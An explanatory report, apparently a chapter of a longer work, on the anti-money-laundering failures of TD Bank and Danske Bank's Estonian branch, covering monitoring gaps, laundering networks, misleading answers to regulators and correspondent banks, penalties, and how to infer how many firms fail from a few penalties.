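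- The list of countries that triggered closer monitoring received no additions after 2013. Adding every high-risk country to the scenarios for cash machines would have increased monthly alerts by more than 250 percent, and managers approved only changes that left the number of alerts the same or reduced it.
- In 2011 the bank switched off several scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them. They stayed off until late 2022.

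A bank can discover that its thresholds are too high by examining transactions just below them. If many are suspicious, it lowers the threshold. In February 2018 another American bank settled with the Justice Department, partly because it had stopped doing these tests. TD Bank had also effectively stopped by the beginning of that year, but its compliance officer told an oversight committee that TD, unlike the other bank, did "a lot of analysis" below each threshold. From 2018 to 2022 TD tested one of its roughly 40 American scenarios.

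The largest gap was in payments that no scenario covered. American banks send one another wages, bill payments and other transfers through a network called the Automated Clearing House (ACH). In 2012 TD Bank raised its risk rating for domestic ACH payments to "medium", largely because it was not monitoring them. Staff proposed scenarios to cover them, but an executive in the global AML group rejected the proposal. Another employee raised the matter in 2019 and 2020, also without success.

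A 2017 review correctly recorded that the bank did not actively monitor domestic ACH payments. Later reviews reported that the software covered ACH, although it covered only the small international part. Nobody tested which types of transaction reached the software, so the mistake remained in the reviews until the end of the period FinCEN examined.

### What the 92 percent and the 80 percent measure

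The two authorities published different figures for the share of transactions that TD Bank failed to monitor:

| | U.S. Department of Justice | FinCEN |
|---|---|---|
| Share unmonitored | 92% of transactions, 74% of their value | Over 80% of activity |
| Share of what | All the bank's transactions | ACH payments, certain funds transfers, and certain monetary instruments such as cheques |
| Amount | 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion | Trillions of dollars |
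| Period | January 2018 to April 2024 | 2012 to May 2024 |

TD Bank failed to monitor 92 percent of its transactions by number and 74 percent by value. The U.S. Department of Justice's case summary, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, gives the 92 percent as a share of "volume" and then gives the $18.3 trillion, so readers can easily mistake the 92 percent for a share of the money.

The payments the software missed were smaller on average than those it monitored. If 14.6 billion transactions were 92 percent of the total, the bank monitored about 1.3 billion. If $18.3 trillion was 74 percent of the value, it monitored about $6.4 trillion. The average unmonitored transaction was therefore about $1,250 and the average monitored one about $5,000. Concentrating on larger payments is a defensible priority, but it meant that a launderer who used many small payments was unlikely to be caught.

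FinCEN's "over 80%" covers only some types of transaction. Among these, the bank lacked the codes it needed to monitor 98 percent of domestic ACH payments, and it failed to monitor about half of its funds transfers and nearly all monetary instruments. FinCEN does not say whether its percentage refers to the number of transactions or their value. If it refers to value, the comparable figure is 74 percent, and FinCEN's higher share makes sense because it covers the types with the worst coverage.

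Both figures include payments such as wages and electricity bills, so neither measures the amount of crime. The Justice Department describes the unmonitored payments as a mixture of lower-risk and higher-risk transactions. FinCEN identified about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions that TD Bank failed to report accurately and on time. That is less than 0.01% of the $18.3 trillion that the bank's software did not monitor, although FinCEN did not claim to have found every suspicious transaction.

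### Zelle: a threshold that customers could hardly reach

TD Bank's monitoring did not always work even for the types of payment it covered. Zelle is a service for sending money to other people's bank accounts by phone. TD Bank introduced it for personal customers in April 2017, after AML staff had begun to assess its risks. By the end of 2023, these customers had made about 300 million Zelle transactions worth more than $75 billion, an average of roughly $250 each.

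In 2020 the bank added Zelle to two existing scenarios that it had designed for wire transfers, which tend to be larger and less frequent. The scenarios raised an alert only if a personal account received at least $10,000 in five business days, or sent at least $9,000. But Zelle had a limit of $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days.

A customer who sent the daily maximum of $2,500 from Monday would reach $10,000 on Thursday, triggering an alert and using up his allowance for the month. If he instead sent $1,700 a day for five days, he would total $8,500 and trigger no alert. An alert was therefore possible only for someone who used almost the entire monthly allowance within a week. The U.S. Department of Justice concluded that the scenarios looked for activity that "effectively could not occur through Zelle".

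The rule worked no better for incoming money. Neither authority explains whether Zelle's limits applied to money received as well as money sent, but this makes little difference for small payments. An illegal massage parlour that received 20 payments of $100 every week would take in $104,000 a year and stay within the limits either way, and its weekly total would be only a fifth of the amount needed for an alert. FinCEN found a group of customers whose transactions it linked to human trafficking at massage parlours. They moved roughly $1 million through the bank, including nearly $15,000 through Zelle, and TD Bank took almost five years to report them.

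TD Bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from these scenarios, but its executives told the OCC in July 2021 that the bank was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. This was literally true, but the bank, according to FinCEN, repeatedly cited such scenarios to at least one regulator without describing their thresholds.

In August 2020 the bank abandoned a plan to add Zelle to its terrorist-financing scenarios because doing so would have produced too many alerts. Employees then requested a new scenario for rapid, small payments. The analysis took more than a year, and managers replied that developing a scenario was "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required. The bank introduced the scenario in February 2023, when it knew that regulators and law enforcement were examining its AML work. It had no specific scenarios for Venmo, PayPal and similar services, through which its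 customers moved over $100 billion.

### Three laundering networks

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, three networks moved at least $671 million through TD Bank between 2018 and 2023.

A group of supposed jewellery and precious-metals businesses moved about $123 million through at least five shell companies. Their main account received more than $122 million in cash without triggering a single automated alert. One of the scenarios the bank had switched off in 2011 would have raised about 161 alerts. The group then moved the money to its other TD accounts, and the software did not examine transfers between accounts at the bank. Branch employees noticed the cash and reported it internally, but the bank filed no SAR until law enforcement drew its attention to the group in April 2022, after nearly $120 million had gone through. Sales staff wrote that the cash made the relationship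 "so lucrative" while AML investigators were asking for documents to explain the deposits.

Another network sent money to TD accounts and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia, moving about $39 million in three years. Five bank employees helped launderers do this. They opened accounts for bribes of $50 to $2,500 each, often without the customer present, and issued far more debit cards than the bank's limit of 15 per business account. One employee received payments through Zelle from accounts he had opened.

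TD Bank's own analysts had described this method in 2019 and recommended that the bank look for corrupt insiders. FinCEN found that the compliance officer had their recommendations removed from a draft briefing to senior AML managers. The bank considered stricter rules for opening accounts but dropped them because they could harm the "customer experience" and would need more staff. Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. The bank learned about the five employees only after police arrested one of them in October 2023.

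The largest network belonged to Da Ying Sze. He moved about $474 million through TD Bank from January 2018 to February 2021, mostly by depositing cash in other people's accounts and immediately taking it out as wire transfers or official bank cheques. FinCEN describes the cash as proceeds of drug dealing and other crimes. Sze, who had tried many banks, told investigators that TD's rules were by far the most permissive. He gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep them processing his transactions. He pleaded guilty in February 2022.

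These three amounts add up to $636 million, $35 million less than the Justice Department's total. The department may have included money from other Colombian accounts that the five employees opened.

### Cash reports without the man who brought the cash

On July 21, 2020, Sze carried out a $372,000 cash transaction at a branch in midtown Manhattan. A surveillance photograph shows him at the counter while the account holder sits in the background. The CTR should have named Sze as the person who brought the cash, but TD Bank left him out and listed the account holders, including the shell companies, as conducting the transaction.

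The bank's software made this mistake more likely by automatically filling in the account holder's details on the form. From June 2019 to February 2021, TD Bank filed 564 CTRs that failed to identify Sze as the person making the transaction. They covered $412,876,589, an average of about $732,000 each. Only 20 reports on his network's accounts contained any sign of his involvement.

These reports named the wrong people, and FinCEN found that investigators wasted time on those people as a result. A false report can therefore be worse for investigators than a missing one. FinCEN would not have noticed the problem by merely counting the reports, since TD Bank did file them and they did show investigators large amounts of cash.

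Some employees later said they thought they did not have to name Sze if the account holder was also present. Poor training could explain that, but not why staff accepted other people's identification from him, in at least one case as a photo of a driving licence on his phone. In January 2026 a branch manager pleaded guilty in connection with the cash reports.

TD Bank also filed more than 1,000 CTRs with missing or wrong information, in many cases because it had not collected any identification for the person making the transaction. The bank had known since 2019 that its software did not check whether staff had entered an identification number, but it gave the repair low priority. It filed more than 4,000 other CTRs, covering over $150 million, weeks late.

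Many branch employees understood what Sze was doing. One saw that his network had bought more than $1 million in official cheques with cash in a day, and asked how that was not money laundering. A colleague in the back office replied, "oh it 100% is". Other branch employees sent referrals to the AML department, which was short of staff and struggled to process them. In August 2020 a manager there approved a procedure that let his team tell branches to stop sending referrals about customers it was already examining, unless the activity changed or continued beyond 60 days. Several branch employees concluded that the bank had decided to accept the risk.

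The compliance officer also received regular reports that singled out companies in Sze's network for their extraordinary use of cash and official cheques. She said she had not read them carefully because she assumed other executives received them too, but she was the only recipient. FinCEN found that her one comment during this period was a request to receive the report quarterly instead of monthly.

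TD Bank eventually filed SARs, many of them late, on over 70 percent of the network's transactions by value. Only six of the SARs named Sze as a subject, and those covered less than 10 percent of his illicit activity at the bank. The bank did not correct the relevant SARs for almost two years after law enforcement told it that Sze had made the transactions.

### Who knew about the gaps

AML staff were the first to know about the gaps in monitoring, as the rejected 2012 proposal shows, and they joked about the consequences. In October 2021, two AML employees discussed what criminals would think of the bank's controls, and one said "Easy target". Another employee, asked why the bank had not stopped a particular kind of laundering, replied that TD was "the most convenient bank", a reference to its advertising slogan.

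Internal auditors found some of the problems. In 2018 they reported that the list of high-risk countries was out of date, and in 2020 that half of the required scenario reviews had been outstanding for three years. The boards received these findings and the plans for dealing with them. But the auditors often checked whether a control existed without checking that it worked, and they did not discover that the software did not monitor whole categories of payment.

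Outside consultants criticised the scenarios in 2018, 2019 and 2021. In the summer of 2023, a consultant warned that the bank's replacement system would raise many more alerts, partly because it would cover cheques and more wire transfers. A senior AML manager wrote in August, "WOW, there is a significant difference." The global head of AML learned of the difference but did not tell the boards or the regulators.

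From August 2023 to February 2024, TD Bank executives received at least four presentations comparing the old system's coverage with the new one's. One included an estimate that the new system would cover an additional $220 billion of transactions a month. According to FinCEN, the executives neither introduced temporary controls nor notified regulators. This is harder to excuse than the 2012 decision, because the bank was already under investigation for its AML failures.

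It is less clear what the directors knew. They knew that AML work was understaffed and that important projects were late, and FinCEN criticises them for responding slowly. But it found no evidence that anyone had told them about the gaps in the scenarios before late in the period. The reporting lines made it more likely that they would not be told. The officer legally responsible for American compliance had no direct authority over the head of AML technology, who ran the monitoring system and answered to the global head in Canada.

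Regulators had known for years that the monitoring was weak, but not how much it missed. In 2015 the OCC told TD Bank to monitor high-risk customers more closely. The bank began developing monitoring scenarios for these customers, stopped in October 2016 for lack of resources, and stopped again in 2017 partly because of the cost. It told OCC examiners in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that it was developing the scenarios, but never introduced them.

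The bank started to deal with the larger gaps only after a regulator became aware of them. It then told the regulator that it had not monitored ACH payments because it had historically rated them low-risk. In fact, it had rated them "medium" or higher since 2012, and it later admitted that it could find no documents to support its explanation. TD Bank's main failure was in monitoring, but it also failed at times to answer truthfully.

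### What TD Bank paid

The bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, file inaccurate CTRs and fail to maintain an adequate AML programme. Its holding company pleaded guilty to causing the CTR and programme failures. According to the government announcement, republished by the IRS as *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), TD was the first American bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering.

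As in the Binance settlement, the authorities counted some of the same dollars more than once:

| Authority | Announced amount | Already counted elsewhere | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $1,886.9 million | – | $1,886.9 million |
| FinCEN | $1,300 million | $543 million | $757 million |
| OCC | $450 million | – | $450 million |
| Federal Reserve | $123.5 million | $123.5 million | – |
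| Total | $3,760.4 million | $666.5 million | $3,093.9 million |

After credits, the penalties cost TD Bank about $3.09 billion. FinCEN credited $543 million that the bank was paying to the Justice Department and the OCC, and the Justice Department credited $123.5 million of its forfeiture towards the Federal Reserve's penalty.

The Justice Department reduced its penalty by 20 percent because TD Bank had cooperated and begun fixing the problems. It did not give the bank full credit because the bank had been slow to disclose relevant AML concerns during the investigation. FinCEN made a similar complaint.

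The OCC also capped the total assets of TD's two American banks at about $434 billion. Unlike a fine, the cap keeps costing TD money for as long as it must turn away profitable business. Investors have also sued TD, claiming that it misled them about its controls.

### Repairs and the review of old transactions

TD Bank has to pay for two monitors. The plea agreement requires one for three years, and FinCEN's order requires another for four. FinCEN may shorten or extend its monitor's term, as in Binance's case. FinCEN's monitor also oversees a review of which employees took part in the monitoring failures or didn't report them to their superiors.

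The bank nearly doubled its AML staff in the six months to May 2024. In fiscal 2026 it spent US$561 million on repairing its American AML programme, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank as it reports* (2026). It expects to spend another US$350 million to US$400 million the following year. Chief executive Raymond Chun said in December 2026 that he was confident the bank would complete management's planned actions during 2027. That may not end the process, because the bank still has to show that the changes last. These forecasts come from management, which also wants to open 100 new American branches by the end of 2028 and needs regulators' approval for them.

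The unfinished work includes the know-your-customer programme and the lookback, according to MarketBeat's *What Toronto Dominion Bank (TD) Said on Its Q4 Earnings Call*. For the lookback, FinCEN's order requires a consultant to examine transactions made between 2018 and the date the new monitoring system is fully in place, including ACH payments, Zelle transfers and cheques deposited by phone. The consultant's report is due by April 2027. TD Bank then has the same amount of time to file the missing SARs as Binance had.

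This lookback should recover much more than Binance's, because TD Bank knew who held its accounts and kept records of their payments. For example, a separate Ponzi scheme moved more than $300 million through TD Bank from 2018 to 2023. The bank began filing SARs after law enforcement asked about the scheme in 2021, but they covered only about 1 percent of the suspicious activity. In 2024 it used its records to file a SAR on about 98 percent of the transactions.

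Cash transactions will be harder to reconstruct. Until April 2021, a customer could exchange cash for an official cheque at a TD branch without the transaction appearing on any account statement. If a teller entered only the account holder's name on a CTR, the ledger does not show who made the transaction. Investigators could identify Sze from surveillance footage and from employees who remembered him, but they may have neither for a less conspicuous customer who deposited cash in 2018.

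## Danske Bank Estonia: false answers to the banks that relied on it

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, admitted in December 2022 that it had deceived American banks about the customers and controls of its branch in Estonia. The branch needed accounts at those banks because many of its customers made payments in dollars. Between 2007 and 2016, the branch sent about $160 billion through these accounts for customers based outside Estonia, including many from Russia.

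The branch also knew too little about these customers, monitored them poorly and reported few of them. American banks and European supervisors noticed signs of this from 2007 onwards and kept asking about it, but the business lasted until January 2016, largely because Danske gave them false or misleading answers.

The evidence is unusually firm because Danske agreed that everything in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* was true, whereas Binance and TD Bank admitted only part of what FinCEN found. The other main source is the *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), which Danske commissioned from the Danish law firm Bruun & Hjejle. The firm reviewed over 12,000 documents and held 74 interviews. Because it also advised Danske on other matters, it did not call its work impartial or fully independent.

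### How the dollars travelled

Danske bought the Finnish bank Sampo in 2007 for just over €4 billion. The purchase included a small Estonian subsidiary, which Danske turned into a branch in 2008. The Estonian bank had served Russian customers since the 1990s, and Danske continued this business under the name Non-Resident Portfolio. The portfolio had between 3,000 and 4,000 customers at any time. They were no more than 4 percent of the branch's customers but accounted for about 40 percent of its payments by value and, in 2013, 99 percent of its profits before credit losses.

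Many of these customers were shell companies, which do no real business and can hide who owns the money. Branch employees sometimes set up these companies for a "consulting fee". A few customers were unregulated middlemen who sent money on behalf of clients the branch did not know.

A dollar payment from Tallinn normally had to pass through a correspondent bank in the United States. Everyone who handled or supervised the payment had to take something on trust:

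| Participant | What it could see | What it took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian branch | Its customers' files, and the sender and recipient of each payment | What customers said about their owners and business, where the branch asked at all |
| Head office in Copenhagen | The branch's profits and reports | That the branch followed its own procedures |
| American correspondent banks | The names and amounts in each dollar payment | Danske's account of its customers and controls |
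| US authorities | Reports from the American banks | That those banks knew enough to recognise suspicious payments |

Head office could have checked the branch's records itself if it had moved the branch onto the group's computer systems. It planned to do so but dropped the plan in August 2008 because of the cost. The executive board's minutes record that the bank would therefore need to make an extra effort on compliance. The branch kept its own systems, and many of its documents were in Estonian or Russian, so head office depended on the branch's account of itself almost as much as an outside bank did.

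### What the first American bank asked

The American court papers call the three correspondent banks U.S. Bank 1, 2 and 3. Staff from Bank 1 visited Tallinn in September 2008. Branch employees told them, falsely, that the branch had no representative office in Moscow and that every customer had to attend a meeting in Estonia. But the employees also disclosed that they had no automated monitoring, and that when Bank 1 asked about a suspicious customer, they advised the customer to split its business among two or three companies so that Bank 1's software would not detect it.

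Bank 1 objected in writing. On November 7, Danske's head of compliance and other managers called Bank 1 and retracted the true parts of what Danske had told it. They said that Bank 1 had misunderstood and that customers split their activity for transparency. They also said that the group's monitoring software would be extended to Tallinn by the end of 2009, but it never was.

One customer shows how the deception worked. In December 2011 Bank 1 asked the branch about a shell company that appeared to be dealing with parties under American sanctions, including whether the branch had any more information about the company or its affiliates. The company's relationship manager named the owner but answered "no" to the question about further information, although the owner had three other accounts at the branch. Two months later Bank 1 told the branch to stop sending the company's payments. The manager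 replied, truthfully, that the company no longer had an account, but the company had closed it itself, and its owner carried on through three other shell companies. Bank 1 could search its own data for the first company's name, but only the branch knew that all four had the same owner.

In April 2013 branch executives assured Bank 1 that the branch had automated monitoring and did not use outside agents to find customers. Both statements were false. Bank 1 then asked head office, and in June Danske's chief risk officer told it that the branch followed Copenhagen's compliance principles, which was also wrong. The branch sent $34 billion through Bank 1 for non-resident customers between 2011 and 2013.

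Bank 1 decided that summer to end the relationship, but it let the branch close the account voluntarily because it wanted to keep Danske as a client. Danske's chief risk officer had preferred closing it voluntarily to "the ignominy of their telling us".

Employees of Bank 1 later said they would have recommended closing the account immediately if they had known the truth about the monitoring. They may well have meant it, but the bank also had good reason to present itself as a victim. Bank 1 had known since 2008 that the branch had helped customers avoid its software. It rated the branch high-risk, and the branch's payments led to a significant number of suspicious activity reports. Bank 1 still kept the account open for another five years, so Danske's lies only partly explain why it did not leave sooner.

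### The replacement bank

Danske approached Bank 3 in July 2013 and said it wanted to concentrate its payments with fewer banks. It did not mention Bank 1's concerns. Bank 3 asked for an overview of the branch's customers, including those outside Estonia, and for confirmation that head office made sure the branch met Danish standards.

The Danske employee handling the request immediately told a superior that the bank could not confirm this because the branch lacked proper monitoring. The head of compliance nevertheless assured colleagues in August that the branch met the standard. In the same email, he acknowledged that the branch did not check incoming payments against sanctions lists, but reasoned that Bank 3's software would reject the payments the branch failed to stop, even though Bank 3 was relying on the branch's controls.

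His written confirmation apparently never reached Bank 3, but a presentation and several forms made similar claims. The branch's head of anti-money-laundering work completed the forms:

| Subject | What Danske told Bank 3 in 2013 | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk customers | The branch had none | The man who completed the form had co-written a memo in 2012 about the branch's high-risk customers |
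| Presence in Russia | The branch had none | Employees worked in a customer's Moscow office until 2015 |
| Monitoring | Partly automatic, using the branch's own software | The branch had no automatic monitoring |
| Identifying customers | The branch had a process for it | Some customers were middlemen with unknown clients, and the same man had suggested dropping them in 2010 |
| Meetings | Every non-resident customer met staff in person | Representatives could open accounts from Russia and other countries |

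Bank 3 opened the account in October 2013. By early 2014 Danske's own auditors had shown its head office in Copenhagen that much of this was false, but Danske did not correct it. In July 2014 a senior compliance manager at Danske reassured Bank 3 so well that it cancelled a planned visit to Estonia. He later admitted that his answers had been "imprecise".

On December 19, 2014, the same manager received a summary of the Estonian supervisor's highly critical inspection report. That day Bank 3 asked Danske for more information about audits and regulatory reviews of the branch. An employee in Tallinn drafted a detailed and largely honest reply. The manager edited it to suggest that the problems were minor and already solved, and did not mention the inspection.

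In May 2015 Bank 3 told Danske not to send it any more payments for shell companies. Danske took no action until August, when it increased these payments because Bank 2 had decided to stop processing the branch's payments and Danske needed another route. It sent more than $200 million of non-resident payments through Bank 3 before it closed the portfolio. A senior compliance executive warned colleagues not to create a situation in which Bank 2 "suddenly feels the need to share their concerns" with American regulators.

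About $3.8 billion passed through Bank 3 in all. Together with the $34 billion at Bank 1, that makes up less than a quarter of the $160 billion. Danske admitted misleading all three banks, but the court papers contain far less detail about what it told Bank 2.

### Howard Wilkinson's warnings

On December 27, 2013, Howard Wilkinson, a senior employee at the branch, emailed an executive board member and managers in Copenhagen under the heading "knowingly dealing with criminals in Estonia Branch". He wrote that a customer had filed false accounts with Companies House, the British company register. After he raised this, a branch employee had helped the customer file new accounts, which were also false. Wilkinson reported more customers over the following months. He could compare the branch's files with the public register.

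Head office sent auditors from outside the branch, and they confirmed some of his main points within days. Earlier internal audits, conducted almost entirely by Estonian staff, had been much more favorable. One had given the branch's anti-money-laundering work the best possible rating in November 2012.

At least some of the information missing from the files was left out on purpose. An employee told three of the auditors that the branch did not identify certain owners because the information could cause problems for customers if the Russian authorities asked for it.

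A working group of senior managers met on February 7, 2014, and agreed to stop accepting new offshore customers and to close all business with middlemen. Within a week it allowed exceptions to the ban on new customers. It heard on February 14 that the middleman business had closed, but Bruun & Hjejle found that some middlemen kept making payments.

The group also had to decide whether to tell the authorities. A Danske lawyer in London initially thought the bank should inform British law enforcement. The head of compliance told other executives that the lawyer had said the opposite. By late April, managers were citing the lawyer's supposed opinion as a reason not to report to any authority.

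In April an outside consultancy listed 17 deficiencies in the branch's controls. Danske hired an investigation firm in May but cancelled the contract after objections from two executives, at least one of whom feared more "drama". The bank did not investigate branch employees until newspapers reported on the case in 2017.

Danske admits that it told neither the authorities nor the American banks about Wilkinson's allegations until the Danish supervisor asked in late 2017. Bruun & Hjejle did find an email from April 2014 that mentions an "informal call" with the Estonian supervisor about the whistleblower, but it found no other trace of such a call.

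Danske Bank chose to wind down the portfolio slowly, partly because the portfolio was valuable and the bank hoped to sell its Baltic business. About $40 billion more passed through the United States after Wilkinson's first warnings. The bank admits on its website that it reacted too late and too slowly.

### Two supervisors and one source of information

Estonia and Denmark shared supervision of Danske's Tallinn branch. Estonia's financial supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon, checked whether the branch obeyed Estonian anti-money-laundering rules. The Danish Financial Supervisory Authority (FSA) supervised Danske as a whole, including how its managers controlled the branch. The FSA therefore got much of its information about the branch from Danske in Copenhagen, which got it from the branch.

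The weakness of this arrangement was visible in the first year. In June 2007 the Russian central bank warned the Danish FSA about suspicious transactions in Estonia worth billions of roubles a month. The FSA asked Danske for an explanation, and Danske replied in August that an Estonian inspection had found that the bank complied with the law. The inspection report was critical, but head office did not receive an English summary until September, so the people who wrote the reply may not have known that.

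According to the Danish FSA, Danske's head of legal affairs and its chief auditor both said there were no problems. The FSA passed this on to Finantsinspektsioon, which had just found problems itself.

In 2012, Finantsinspektsioon wrote to the Danish FSA about the branch's concentration of high-risk customers, and the FSA asked Danske about it. Danske asked the branch, which produced a memo praising its own procedures, and head office repeated many of the memo's claims to the FSA without checking them. In October that year, the FSA sent the US Federal Reserve a statement supporting Danske's application to open a New York branch. When Estonian concerns reached the FSA again in April 2013, Danske's head of compliance told colleagues that the FSA was "now very worried" because of what it had told the Americans.

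The branch arranged a meeting with Finantsinspektsioon that month and wrote the minutes itself. It included a sentence saying the supervisor accepted that the bank's internal rules met the requirements. Finantsinspektsioon added that the branch's appetite for risk looked above average for Estonia. Danske sent the minutes to the Danish FSA as reassurance.

Finantsinspektsioon then inspected how the branch worked in practice, from March 10 to 21 and from June 9 to July 31, 2014 (Finantsinspektsioon, 2019). It found no evidence that the branch followed its written procedures. Employees had coached customers on avoiding checks and had asked suspicious customers to close their own accounts, although the law required the branch to end such relationships itself and report them.

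The Estonian supervisor imposed sanctions in July 2015. Its Danish counterpart followed in March 2016, after the last accounts had closed. The branch's loss of its remaining dollar correspondent also helped end the business.

The Estonian supervisor, Finantsinspektsioon, claimed in *The internal report of Danske is clear evidence* (2018) that Bruun & Hjejle's investigation had confirmed its earlier findings. The claim has good support, as the Estonian central bank's *Exceptional release of cross-border payments made by banks in Estonia* lists five years between 2007 and 2014 in which Finantsinspektsioon informed the Danish authorities of its findings. But Finantsinspektsioon's follow-up inspection in 2009 was milder than its first, and eight years passed between its first critical report and the sanctions of 2015.

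### How much of the €200 billion was dirty

Newspapers usually quote a figure of €200 billion for the scandal. Bruun & Hjejle use it for the "flow", meaning all the money that non-resident customers received from outside and then sent out again between 2007 and 2015. They converted 32 currencies into euros and excluded transfers between these customers to avoid counting the same money twice. The total is approximately accurate, but it includes legitimate payments as well as criminal ones. The $160 billion in the American case is smaller because it covers only transactions through US banks.

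To find suspicious customers, the investigators took everyone at the branch with a foreign address, owner or similar connection, about 15,000 customers in all. They checked these customers against a list of risk indicators and started with those who matched the most. By September 2018 they had examined about 6,200 and considered almost all of them suspicious, for these main reasons:

| Main reason for suspicion | Customers (approximate) |
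|---|---|
| Shared an address or other details with suspicious customers | 3,500 |
| Payments did not match published revenue | 1,700 |
| Publicly linked to known laundering schemes | 500 |
| Other suspicious features or behaviour | 450 |
| Payments with suspicious parties at other banks | 50 |

It would be wrong to apply the same rate to the remaining 8,800, who had fewer warning signs. The investigators also used a low standard, as they should for a suspicious activity report. They counted a customer as suspicious if they found a ground for suspicion and could not rule it out. They did not assess each payment. They expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious but gave no estimate.

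A bank also rarely has the information to prove laundering. It can see who sent money to its customer and where the customer sent it next, but often not where the money originally came from or ended up.

Even so, the branch reported far less than it could have. Over the whole period, it filed reports on only 653 customers in the portfolio. Estonia's Financial Intelligence Unit, which receives such reports, asked the branch about 1,007 customers.

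Courts have established criminal responsibility for a much smaller amount. Irene Ellert, who ran a Copenhagen firm that set up and managed shell companies, received nine years in prison for helping to launder 29 billion Danish kroner (DKK) through the branch, according to Dagens PS's *Kvinna tvättade 29 miljarder genom Danske Bank*. That is about €3.9 billion, or 2 percent of the €200 billion that flowed through the branch. The court convicted her without knowing which crimes had produced the money. The true amount laundered is probably well above 2 percent, since one trial can cover only a few companies, but nobody has shown that it comes close to the full €200 billion.

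### Why prosecutors charged bank fraud

In *United States of America v. Danske Bank A/S*, the U.S. Department of Justice charged Danske with a single count of conspiracy to commit bank fraud. Prosecutors accused Danske of obtaining and keeping dollar accounts by lying to the banks that provided them. They did not accuse it of failing to file reports with FinCEN.

Danske had no branch or banking subsidiary in the United States (WilmerHale, 2023). *Factual Statement Is a Tale of Whistleblowing*, a post on the legal blog Money Laundering Watch, presumes that prosecutors avoided the Bank Secrecy Act because it was doubtful whether the Act applied to Danske's activities in Estonia.

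The American case shows that one deputy's false answers can weaken another's work. The American banks had to monitor and report the payments, and Danske denied them information they needed to do so. The case isn't another example of a firm that withheld reports from the US government, because the victims were private banks and the plea did not concern a duty to report to the government.

Danske admitted that it had given the Danish FSA inaccurate answers, and Bruun & Hjejle found that the branch's procedures broke Estonian law. This evidence deserves more weight than the American charge in judging how firms report to governments.

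### The settlement of December 2022

Danske agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*. The department credited toward this about $850 million that the bank was paying to the Danish authorities and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which had brought a parallel civil case. Some of the SEC's settlement overlapped with the Justice Department and Danish settlements.

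| Authority | Announced amount | Already counted elsewhere | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | $2,059 million | about $850 million | about $1,210 million |
| SEC | about $413 million | about $234 million | $178.6 million |
| Danish authorities | DKK 4.749 billion (about $670 million) | – | about $670 million |
| Total | | | about $2.06 billion |

The Danish amount comes from the investor site wallstreet-online's *Größter Bankenprozess Dänemarks*, which breaks it down into a fine of DKK 3.5 billion and DKK 1.249 billion in confiscated money. The Paypers' *Nordea faces almost USD 1 billion fine request in Danish AML case* (2026) puts the fine at about €332 million, or roughly DKK 2.5 billion, which it describes as a quarter of the suspicious transactions that Danish authorities had identified. The larger fine is more likely to be right, because Dagens PS's *Nordea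 riskerar miljardböter i historiskt penningtvättsmål* also gives it, and because that fine, the confiscated money and the SEC's penalty add up to almost exactly the $850 million credit.

Danske settled in Denmark without a trial. Nordea, another large Nordic bank, contested similar charges and became the first bank to stand trial in Denmark for breaking the money-laundering law. In November 2026 the court convicted it on two of seven points and fined it less than 3 percent of what prosecutors wanted, according to ABC Color's *Condenan al banco Nordea a multa de 20,7 millones* (2026). The facts were different, so Danske might not have done as well in court, but the result is a reason not to treat the size of a negotiated penalty as a measure of what prosecutors could have proved.

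### After the plea

The plea put Danske on probation for three years, until December 2025. The Justice Department accepted an independent expert chosen by Danske's own regulator, whereas Binance and TD Bank each had to pay for monitors who report to the American authorities. Danske had already left Estonia in 2019, on the Estonian supervisor's orders.

In early 2025 the United States agreed to share $50 million of the forfeited money with Estonia in return for its help with the case. That is about 4 percent of the roughly $1.2 billion the U.S. Department of Justice had collected. According to the department's *U.S. Transfers $50M in Forfeited Assets to the Republic of Estonia*, Estonia must spend the money on fighting financial crime, including training for investigators across the Baltic and Nordic countries, and an outside auditor can review the spending.

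The clearest convictions of individuals are of people who served the branch's customers. A Danish appeal court upheld Ellert's sentence, the longest for economic crime in Danish history, and a Lithuanian citizen received six years in the same case. Thomas Borgen, Danske's chief executive, resigned in 2018, and Danish prosecutors dropped their case against him in 2021. Bruun & Hjejle had concluded that he, the chairman and the board did not breach their legal obligations to the bank.

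The investigators considered 42 employees and agents of the branch suspicious, and Danske reported eight former employees to the Estonian police. Estonia opened its own investigation of individuals and gave the United States some of the evidence.

The European Union has since created an Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which started work in Frankfurt in July 2025. From 2028 it is due to directly supervise about 40 high-risk financial groups that operate in several member states. It could then examine a head office and a foreign branch together, without one national supervisor having to persuade another. It will still need to send inspectors to the branches, because a supervisor that only questions head office may get the kind of answers Danske gave the Danish FSA.

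## What a few large penalties show about other firms

Thousands of firms have duties similar to those of Danske Bank, Binance and TD Bank, and most have never paid a large penalty. These three may be exceptions, or they may be the ones the authorities happened to catch.

Deciding between these would require knowing how reliable firms are. A firm's reliability is the share of reportable events it reports accurately and on time. A reportable event is anything the law requires the firm to report, such as a $12,000 cash deposit or a series of payments it has reason to suspect. If a bank has 1,000 such events in a year and reports 900 of them correctly by the deadline, its reliability is 90 percent. The 564 cash reports in which TD Bank left out Da Ying Sze count as failures, even though the bank filed them.

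An examiner can calculate this figure for cash reports but not for suspicious activity, because nobody has a full list of the events that a bank should have found suspicious. Penalties don't provide the figure either, because a firm pays one only if the authorities detect its failure, consider it serious and pursue it to the end. A firm that avoids a penalty at any of these stages looks the same from outside as one that reports everything.

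### How many failing firms three penalties imply

Suppose there are 50 large firms and the authorities have penalised three of them. The number of failing firms then depends on the chance that a failing firm ends up with a penalty:

| Chance of a penalty | Calculation | Expected number of failing firms | Share of the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 ÷ 0.6 | 5 | 10% |
| 30% | 3 ÷ 0.3 | 10 | 20% |
| 10% | 3 ÷ 0.1 | 30 | 60% |

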